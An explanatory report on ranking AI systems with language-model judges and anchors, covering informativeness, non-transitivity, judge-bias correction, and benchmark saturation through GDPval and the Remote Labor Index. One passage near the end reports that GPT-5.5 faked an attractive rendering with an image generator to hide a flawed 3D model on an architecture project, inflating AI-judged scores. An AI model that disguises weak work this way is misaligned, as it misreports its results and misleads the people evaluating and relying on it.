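Uninformative tasks make a benchmark smaller than it looks. Suppose we want to show that model A is better than model B, and that A does better on 55% of the tasks where their verdicts against the anchor differ. The simplest method is a *sign test*, which ignores all other tasks and asks whether A's lead on these could be chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues allow a 5% risk of declaring A better when it isn't, and want an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real. For a true share p, a standard approximation gives the number of informative tasks as

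n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p = 0.55, the fraction is about 24.8 and its square rounds up to 617, the number in the paper.

Dividing by the informativeness gives the total number of tasks, which is 617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,012 with the best anchor and 617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 tasks. Larger leads need far fewer tasks, because n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead. A 60% share needs 251 tasks with the best anchor and 341 with o3, and a 70% share needs 61 and 83.

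By the same formula, 750 tasks are enough to detect a share of about 55.8% with the best anchor and 56.8% with o3. This small difference depends on distinguishing slight from clear verdicts. If an evaluator counts only wins and losses, at most 17% of tasks are informative with o3 as the anchor, and confirming a 55% share would take around 3,500 tasks.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* needs somewhat less data than the sign test because it uses the margins more fully. It gives more weight to a task where A wins clearly and B loses clearly than to one where A wins slightly and B ties. In simulations with an average informativeness of 54%, it needed 930 tasks to detect a 55% share, while the sign test needs 1,143. However, the Wilcoxon test makes stronger assumptions about the data, and 930 tasks is still more than the benchmark contains.

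Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ranked the models on random subsets of 50 to 750 tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, the all-pairs ranking on average agreed with human votes about as well on small subsets as on large ones. The rankings from single anchors agreed less on small subsets and caught up at around 600 tasks. The ranking from o3 stayed far behind even with all 750, so a shortage of data may not be the only problem. Other models beat o3 only on tasks where o3 did badly, and a model that does well on those tasks may not be better in general.

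### Anchor or judge?

Evaluators usually think harder about the judge than about the anchor. With all pairs compared, the best of the five judges, GPT-OSS 120B, had a tau of 0.514 with the human ranking, and the worst, Qwen3 8B, had 0.333. That is a gap of 0.181. With the judge held constant, the gap between the best and worst anchors ran from 0.162 for Qwen3 8B to 0.295 for GPT-OSS 20B. (A summary in the paper puts the range at 0.181 to 0.305.)

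A good judge did not make up for a bad anchor. GPT-OSS 120B had a tau of only 0.305 with o3 as the anchor, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B averaged 0.343 across all 22 anchors.

This comparison exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Standard deviations are a fairer measure. For agreement with the human ranking, the standard deviation was about 0.07 across the judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 across the anchors, depending on the judge. So a typical change of anchor matters about as much as a typical change of judge, or slightly less. Without o3, the gaps between the best and worst anchors shrink to between 0.13 and 0.20. Still, avoiding the strongest model as the anchor costs nothing, while a better judge usually costs more to run.

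For every judge, the best anchor's ranking agreed with people more than the all-pairs ranking did. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.581 for the best anchor and 0.495 for all pairs. The highest of 22 noisy results will often be above the result they approximate, so this doesn't mean that one anchor is better than a full comparison. An evaluator also couldn't have known in advance which anchor would be best. Qwen3 235B, for example, was the second-best anchor by agreement with people but one of the worst by agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

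### Close comparisons are noisy

A middling anchor may be harder to judge against, because many competitors are about as good as it is and judges are least reliable when two outputs are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested this by having six small judges compare pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated, with each pair shown in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict both times for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ratings, but for only 66% of the closest pairs.

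These contradictions had little effect on the accuracy of the rankings. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with the judge's consistency on the furthest pairs (Spearman correlation of 0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on the closest pairs (0.25, which could easily be chance).

The Bradley–Terry model explains the difference. If two competitors' strengths differ by Δ, reversing a verdict between them changes the log-probability of the data by exactly |Δ|. A reversal between near equals is almost as likely under the model as the original verdict, so it is weak evidence of a faulty judge. Such errors also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Comparisons with an anchor much stronger than the competitors are easier to judge, but nearly all of them have the same result.

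With a single anchor, each competitor faces only one opponent, so the judge's errors have to cancel out across tasks. They won't if they all favor the same side. When GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent verdicts on the school texts, it chose whichever text came first 97% of the time. Evaluators who use a middling anchor therefore have a particular reason to run each comparison in both orders.

Brocai and Becker's texts came from schools, and their judges were small, so the size of these effects may differ for chat answers. They similarly recommend choosing tasks that produce answers of widely varying quality, which is a different aim from making tasks as hard as possible. If a task is so easy that every answer is good, or so hard that every answer is bad, the answers will be close in quality and hard for the judge to rank.

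### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid a general-purpose anchor when they can, because even the best one leaves many pairs undecided. Sometimes one model is the natural point of comparison. For instance, a researcher testing a new training method can use the resulting model as the anchor and compare it with existing models, as long as they draw no conclusions about how the existing models compare with each other.

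Comparing all pairs is better when there are at most three models and no natural baseline. Three models form three pairs, so this takes three judgments per task, the same as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With four models, comparing all pairs takes six judgments per task, while using an anchor takes four.

An evaluator comparing four or more models may not need a full ranking. For example, a paper might introduce a method, a cheaper version of it and an enhanced version. Readers will want to know whether the method beats the standard one and whether the enhancement improves it, and comparing each of those pairs directly answers both questions.

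If the evaluator does need a full ranking, the first step is to rule out the strongest and weakest candidate anchors using existing leaderboards, and the second is to run a pilot on a few tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the informativeness of all 22 anchors using ten random tasks and between 3 and 22 competitors. The estimates correlated with the values from the full dataset at 0.86 or higher, and at 0.91 or higher when there were at least eight competitors. In the pilots, o3 had the lowest estimated informativeness, at 42%, and o3 Mini and GPT-4.5 had the highest, at 65%.

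Such a pilot needs fairly few judgments. Comparing all pairs of 22 models on ten tasks takes 2,310, or 14% of the 16,500 in a full run with one anchor, and shows how informative each candidate is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish the anchor's informativeness with the ranking. Readers could then work out how many tasks contributed to the comparison of two models.

### Using several anchors

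A judge can also use more than one anchor. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a weak, a medium and a strong model. The judge compares each answer with all three, in both orders, which takes six calls per question. The weak anchor can separate poor competitors that all lose to the medium one, and the strong anchor can separate good competitors that all beat the medium one.

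The earlier derivation extends to multiple anchors. On a given task, h well-spaced anchors divide the competitors into h + 1 groups and separate about h/(h + 1) of the pairs. Going from one anchor to three raises the share from a half to three quarters but triples the number of judgments. Using the same number of judgments on three times as many tasks with one anchor would give three separate results for each pair, each with a one-in-two chance of being informative. New tasks are therefore a better use of the extra judgments, as long as the evaluator can find them. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment. For a fixed total number of judgments, their rankings agreed better with Chatbot Arena when they used more tasks and fewer comparisons per task.

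Extra anchors also protect against an unlucky choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time in random order and averaged the results over 40 such sequences. A single random anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, and tau rose towards 1 as they added more, so using all 22 would gain 0.08. Replacing the strongest model, which had a tau of 0.82, with a random anchor gains 0.10 on average, slightly more than adding every other model to a random anchor.

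More elaborate schemes choose opponents for each new model. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) places new models on a scale based on human comparisons of older ones. It derives a limit on how precise the new scores can be, and evaluators can use that limit to choose which older models to compare with a new one.

### Middling compared with what?

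Whether an anchor is middling depends on the models it has to rank. o3 was too strong for the 22 models in the experiment, but it could be a good anchor for models at about its own level. Today's leading systems are far ahead of all 22, so Gemma 3 27B would now be a poor anchor for ranking them. Maintainers of a leaderboard that keeps adding better models will have to keep checking whether its anchor is still suitable, particularly since win rates lose precision as they approach 100%.

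The best anchor for ranking also doesn't need to be good, or even of known quality. Gemma 3 27B worked well because its answers fell near the middle of the group, which could have happened even if every answer had been bad. A client's paid-for report has known quality, but if no system can beat it yet, all of them will have a win rate near zero and the comparison will hardly rank them. An evaluator who wants both a ranking and evidence of quality may therefore need two anchors.

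## Does doing better against the same reference make one system better than another?

The system that does better against the same reference is usually the better one, but this inference is weakest for systems of similar quality, which are the ones we most need a ranking to separate. An anchor-based ranking compares two competitors only through their results against a third system, the anchor.

Suppose system A beats system B on 60% of tasks, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. The ranking then depends on which system is the reference.

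| Anchor | Win rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, A 50%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, C 50%, A 40% | B, C, A |

Each anchor gives the wrong order for the two systems that are compared only through it. With A as the anchor, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that C would beat B on 69% of tasks, but C beats B on only 40%.

An anchored ranking can be wrong even when the results contain no cycle. Suppose A beats the anchor on 70% of tasks and B beats it on 73%, but A beats B on 52%. These results fit the order A, B, anchor, but ranking by win rate against the anchor puts B first. Transitivity settles the order of two competitors only if one beats the anchor and the other loses to it. If both win or both lose, the ranking depends on how large their win rates are, so the win rates also have to fit a single scale of strength.

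### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with 20 models. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge read every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities it gave. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

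They distinguish two kinds of failure. *Hard non-transitivity* means that the verdicts on three answers to one instruction don't fit any ranking. This includes cycles and contradictions involving ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. The measure is the percentage of instructions on which this happens.

*Soft non-transitivity* takes the size of the preferences into account. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's probabilities for any two of the three pairs predict its probability for the third. The deviation for one instruction is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C, the soft measure distinguishes a 49% chance of A beating C from no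 chance, while the hard measure treats them the same.

The table gives the percentage of instructions with a hard contradiction for four trios of models. In the "no ties" columns, any average above 0.5 counts as a win, so the only contradictions left are true cycles.

| Gaps within the trio | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
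| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, contradictions were most common when all three models were close in quality, and a test on every trio of the 20 models showed the same pattern. Most contradictions involved near-ties. True cycles were rare, whereas a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one in 25% of trios.

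Position bias accounts for many of the contradictions. For the trio with two small gaps, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a contradiction. On the other 588 instructions, where at least one verdict changed with the order, there were 67 contradictions. Close answers probably cause both the changed verdicts and the contradictions, so position bias may not be responsible for all 67. Xu and colleagues also blame the judge's reasoning, which may apply different criteria to different pairs, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for that.

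Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning first made its verdicts depend less on the order but raised the number of contradictions for this trio from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria lowered the number from 68 to 64.

Transitivity doesn't prove that a judge has good judgment. A judge that always chose the longer answer, for example, would never produce a cycle. Position bias affected more than 96% of the instructions GPT-3.5 Turbo judged, yet it produced few true cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they averaged out the effect of position, other fixed biases decided its verdicts.

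Newer judges also give contradictory verdicts. On long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the problem is common and worse for weaker judges. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies differ in how they treat ties and how close the answers are.

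Evaluators can remove some contradictions by handling ties better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that most contradictions came from ties, which evaluators often record whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers. The researchers instead added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across both orders and chose the most probable outcome. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, their full method cut the share of small sets of answers that contained a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%.

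### Do the contradictions average out?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges contradict themselves on single tasks but argue that the effects largely cancel over hundreds of tasks. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, averaging GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all 805 instructions produced no cycles among the 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models. Using only one randomly ordered call per instruction produced one cycle, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

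The smaller, soft deviations remained after averaging. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Such gaps were enough to change the rankings. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of models had the same place in any two rankings. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings from a fixed baseline are unreliable, but keeping exactly the same place is a strict test. Swapping four separate pairs of neighbors would move eight of the 20 models and still leave a Kendall's tau of 0.96. Most pairs of models also stayed in order when Don-Yehiya and colleagues changed the anchor.

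Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, also found that cycles did little harm overall. Their four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, cycles made up between 0.8% and 4.1% of trios of summaries, although a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle did not consistently bring the ranking closer to the human one. However, these rankings used all pairs, so each system's result was averaged over seven opponents, a protection that a ranking from one anchor lacks.

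Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose a benchmark is split equally between coding, writing and mathematics tasks. The judge ranks three systems A, B, C on the coding tasks, B, C, A on the writing tasks and C, A, B on the mathematics tasks. Each task has a consistent ranking, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the tasks. Adding more tasks in the same proportions won't change this. Social choice theorists have long known this effect from voting, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that it explains some of the apparent inconsistency of language models.

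Human votes don't fit a single scale perfectly either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found that 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models departed from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single score, by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008).

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to test how well two models' results against shared opponents predict the results of their direct matches. The predictions were accurate for unrelated models, where a difference of 1 in predicted log odds corresponded to 0.99 in direct matches, but they understated the differences between related models. The same predicted difference corresponded to 1.28 for two versions of the same model, 1.23 for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.10 for other pairs of models from the same lab.

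Comparing related models through shared opponents understates the gap between them. Results against shared opponents implied that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. One explanation is that related models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Statistical models that allow cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, predicted new votes hardly any better.

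For human votes, then, results against third parties are a good guide to which system is ahead, but a poorer guide to how far a new version is ahead of the old one. A developer who wants to measure that gap should compare the two versions directly.

### Tournaments instead of an anchor

Xu and colleagues address this with a *round-robin tournament*, which compares every pair of systems. They count the judge's probabilities as fractions of a win and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, so no single opponent determines the ranking.

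Replacing the anchor with a tournament improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, but correcting for length improved it more. With AlpacaEval's length correction, the tournament raised Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order instead of 17. Without the correction, it raised tau from 0.632 to 0.684 and reduced the wrong pairs from 35 to 30. The length correction reduced the wrong pairs by 18 with the anchor and by 17 with the tournament.

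The tournament took 152,950 comparisons, against 15,295 with one of the 20 models as the anchor, and each comparison took four judge calls.

A cheaper scheme, *Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking* (SWIM), adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model meets a random opponent on every instruction.
2. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a first estimate of its strength.
3. It meets the opponent with the closest estimated strength that it hasn't yet faced, and the fit is repeated.
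4. Step 3 continues until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already ranked, rounded up.

SWIM matches a new model joining 20 others against five opponents, which takes 4,025 comparisons. Matching it against all 20 would take 16,100, and against a single anchor 805. Ranking 20 models from scratch this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190. Without the length correction, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament did. Close opponents are informative for the same reason that middling anchors are, and the extra contradictions they cause seem to have done little damage to the ranking.

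Other tournaments change the tasks as well. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), models debate each other and a committee of five language models picks the winner. Ranking nine models cost about $45.

A tournament doesn't remove cycles. In the example with three 60% win rates, the Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C equal strength, which is fair to all three but hides that A usually beats B. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at cases where one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77.3% of cases in one set of comparisons and 56.7% in another. Elo ratings updated after each match kept it in 68.2% and 52.5%.

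### Correcting a biased judge

Adding more opponents doesn't help if the judge consistently favors the wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human verdicts to correct the win rate. It adapts a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let θ be the share of comparisons that people think a system won, and p the share that the judge thinks it won. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is how often it agrees when people think the system won. Its *specificity*, q₀, is how often it agrees when people think the system lost. The judge's win rate combines correctly recognized wins with losses it mistook for wins:

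p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A system as good as the anchor would get a win rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, which the formula corrects to 50%. Uncorrected win rates would range only from 30% to 90%, so every difference between systems would shrink to 60% of its true size.

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for all systems, the correction changes their scores but not their order. It can fix a ranking only if the judge's error rates differ between systems, for example because it favors one system's style.

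Lee and colleagues tested this on six early chatbots from Chatbot Arena, which had been compared with random opponents rather than a fixed anchor. They used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the error rates and repeated the test with 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected scores never reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, correction raised the share from 7% to 40%.

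With GPT-4.1, which already ranked the chatbots well, the correction reduced the share from 86% to 46% because the estimated error rates were noisy. When 40% of the votes were used to estimate those rates, the correction helped again, raising the share from 61% to 75%.

The corrected scores are also imprecise. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human labels give a 95% interval ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts. That is too wide to distinguish most systems ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

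An evaluator could instead use the same human labels to estimate the win rate directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can be more precise than the human labels alone. When both are 90%, the corrected judge is more precise for true win rates between about 17% and 83%. None of seven recent judges met the condition in a test on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

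The formula lets evaluators reuse human labels for a new system, even one that wins more or less often than the old ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But a judge that favors a particular style or length will have different error rates for a system that writes that way. Evaluators would then need fresh labels for that system, because the old ones could leave its estimated win rate too high.

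## What happens once outputs surpass the reference?

A win rate can't go above 100%, so an anchor becomes less useful as systems surpass it. At *saturation*, nearly all outputs beat the anchor, and the win rate no longer separates the systems that produced them. If the judge treats the reference as an ideal rather than an output to beat, an output that improves on it can lose points for being different.

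### Precision near 100%

On n tasks, the standard error of a win rate p (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). On AlpacaEval's 805 tasks, that is 1.8 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and only 0.35 points at 99%, so scores near the top look very precise. But a small step in win rate near 100% stands for a large step in Bradley–Terry strength. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), and multiplying it by the standard error of the win rate gives the standard error of the strength:

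SE(s) = 1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

With 805 tasks, the standard error of the win rate's log-odds is about 0.07 at a win rate of 50%, 0.21 at 97% and 0.35 at 99%. A system with a 99% win rate has lost only about eight comparisons, and the estimate of its strength depends almost entirely on those eight.

Suppose the stronger of two systems would beat the weaker on 60% of tasks. If the weaker one wins 50% of its comparisons with the anchor, the model predicts that the stronger one will win 60%, or about 80 more wins in 805 comparisons. If the weaker one wins 99%, the model predicts 99.3% for the stronger one, or fewer than three more wins. Treating the two results as independent, an evaluator would need about 190 tasks in the first case and 5,900 in the second for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

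Judges' mistakes make this worse. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so that it errs one time in ten whichever side deserved to win, a true win rate θ is measured as 0.1 + 0.8θ. Even a system that deserves to win every comparison scores only 90%. Two systems with true win rates of 95% and 99% score 86% and 89.2%, and the estimated gap in strength between them shrinks from 1.65 to 0.30, because the Bradley–Terry model treats mistaken verdicts as real losses. On 805 tasks, the two systems would be more than four standard errors apart with an accurate judge, but just under two apart with this one. Adding tasks reduces the random error but doesn't raise the 90% cap.

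### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval went from hard to nearly saturated within about a year. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, which serves as the anchor. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

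The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI has published. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked the deliverables without being told who or what had produced them. They may sometimes have guessed anyway, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour.

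OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. It counts a tie as a full win, so a system exactly as good as the professionals scores more than 50%. If graders declare a tie in a share t of comparisons, that system scores 50% + t/2, or 55% with 10% ties. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, shows the share of outright wins by default.

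GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, scored 13.7% on wins and ties according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries*, though a cost table in the paper gives 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first published results in September 2025 with 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2026 put the top model at about 74%. The latest figure is 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026).

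By then, the leading models were hard to tell apart. The top five in OpenAI's table scored between 80.3% and 84.9%. If those scores come from the 220 public tasks, the standard error of the difference between first and fifth could be as large as 3.6 points, so the 4.6-point gap could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly behind at 67.3%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues have proposed a way to measure this kind of crowding. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index starts from the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap:

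R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are scores, not Bradley–Terry strengths. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n tasks had only √n. With this adjustment, the five best GDPval scores give an index of 0.896, at the top of the band they call "high" saturation. Without it, using all 220 tasks, the index is 0.20, which they would call "low". In their own data, the two versions of the index ranked 60 benchmarks similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but placed only 18.3% of them in the same band. So the index is better at comparing benchmarks than at deciding whether a particular one is saturated. On the standard version, nearly half of the 60 were saturated.

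Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark isn't saturated just because models have reached human level, since the models may still differ from each other. When a system is compared with an anchor, the win rate estimates the system's strength most precisely when the two are about equally good. So GDPval probably separated the leading systems best when they were about as good as the professionals.

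Disagreement between graders could also put a ceiling on GDPval scores. Two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If every grader made mistakes independently and at the same rate, that would imply an error rate of about 18% and a maximum score of 82%, which GPT-5.5 has exceeded. The error rate probably isn't constant, because experts should disagree mostly about close pairs, and the pairs become less close as the models pull ahead. Counting ties as wins also raises the ceiling. Still, some of a high-scoring model's losses will be grading errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings.

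### Is there no upper limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the professionals' work as the baseline with output from increasingly strong models. This holds for ranking models, since a new baseline near the leading systems would bring win rates back to the middle of the range, where differences are easiest to see.

However, the new scores would no longer measure how the systems compare with professionals, which was GDPval's purpose. Suppose GPT-5.5 became the baseline and a new model beat it on 70% of tasks. Multiplying GPT-5.5's odds against the professionals (5.6) by the new model's odds against GPT-5.5 (2.3) gives about 13 to 1, or a 93% win rate for the new model against the professionals. But no expert would have compared the new model's work with the professionals', and the estimate depends on the assumption that all preferences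 fit one scale.

A stronger baseline also can't help if graders have no difference in quality left to notice. Some requests, such as filling in a standard form, have an answer that is hard to improve on. Two systems that both get it right will tie, even if one is much more capable.

OpenAI has changed the results it reports and the tasks it uses, as well as the baseline. The results table in its *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) leaves out the comparison with professionals and lists Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis. In November, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a gain of 6.2 points on an internal GDPval v2, which uses longer and more complex projects. Harder tasks can make differences between systems visible again while keeping people as the reference.

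Another way to keep a human reference is to make it stronger. Each GDPval task has one professional's deliverable, and that person may have had a bad day. An evaluator could commission five deliverables for each task and count a win only when the model's work is better than all of them. The Bradley–Terry model extends to several competitors by making each one's chance of coming first proportional to e^s. Against k professionals of equal strength, a model with odds w against any one of them comes first with probability

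w / (w + k)

For GPT-5.5, w is about 5.6, so the model's predicted score against five professionals is 5.6 / 10.6, or 53%, which is back in the most informative part of the range. This prediction is rough because it counts ties as wins and assumes that the professionals' strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's work on one of the 220 tasks costs $361 on average, so four more deliverables for each task would cost about $318,000, excluding grading.

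### A human reference that systems have yet to pass

On harder projects, professionals' work is still a good reference. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with one that a paid professional produced, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

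The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Evaluators had graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

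These scores have become more informative as the systems have improved, because the anchor was far too strong for the earlier ones. At a rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240, the formula for the standard error of strength gives 0.41, which is worse than AlpacaEval's at a 99% win rate. At 41.3%, the standard error is 0.13. The lead of 20 points over the next two systems is nearly five standard errors, so it can't plausibly be chance. An anchor that is far too weak also gives imprecise scores, but they become less precise as systems improve.

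GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks use skilled people's work as the reference, so the gap must come mainly from the tasks and from how closely evaluators inspect the results. It therefore means little to say that AI has "reached human level" without saying at what kind of work.

Using AI judges could have hidden the gap. The Decoder reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried them, they ranked the systems correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive rendering, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, which AI judges do badly. If a judge kept inflating scores two and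 a half times, a system with a true score of 40% would get 100%, and the benchmark would look finished when the systems still couldn't do most of the work.

### When the judge treats the reference as the ideal

If a judge scores outputs by how closely they resemble a reference, a copy of the reference gets full marks and everything else gets less, even if it is better. Suppose the reference deserves 7 out of 10 and two systems produce work that deserves 8 and 9. A judge that measures only distance from the reference scores the 8 above the 9 because it is closer to 7. This method ranks systems roughly correctly while they are all worse than the reference, but reverses the ranking once they pass it. A judge that instead compares each output with the reference and picks the better one can still prefer an output that surpasses the reference.

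Several fields had this problem before it arose with chatbots. In news summarization, researchers for years scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. In 2022, Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of systems trained on the standard news collections, although GPT-3 scored lower on ROUGE. Part of the problem was the human references. Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak and colleagues later judged many of the references in those collections to be poor, and paid freelance writers for better ones. Readers rated the best language models' summaries about as highly as the freelancers'. The models' advantage over the old references had therefore mostly reflected the poor quality of those references.

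In machine translation, Haoran Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that some human reference translations were worse than the output of strong systems. They scored translations with models that use the source text but no reference. This avoids penalizing a translation for differing from the reference, but the result depends on how another model rates quality.

Synthetic speech has surpassed its reference in direct listening tests. The 2023 paper StyleTTS 2 reported that listeners preferred its system's output to the human recordings in a widely used collection read by one speaker. It suggested that the recordings sounded odd because they were short audiobook clips heard without the surrounding story. On a second collection, whose sentences were not taken from a longer story, the system only matched the human recordings. Listeners could prefer the synthetic speech because the tests compared it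 directly with the recordings. A measure of similarity to the recordings would have counted the same difference as an error.

### A summary test that stopped ranking models

A judge's grades can also bunch near the top of the scale when it scores each output alone, without an opponent. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge to help choose models for a commercial summarization product. The judge graded each summary for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and freedom from invented content. On 445 contracts summarized by eight models, the average grades differed by 0.002 for invented content, 0.025 for understandability and 0.057 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were similar on three public collections of papers, government reports and patents. On a ten-point scale, the widest difference in overall score among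 five models was 0.41, and no model averaged below 9.97 for avoiding invented content.

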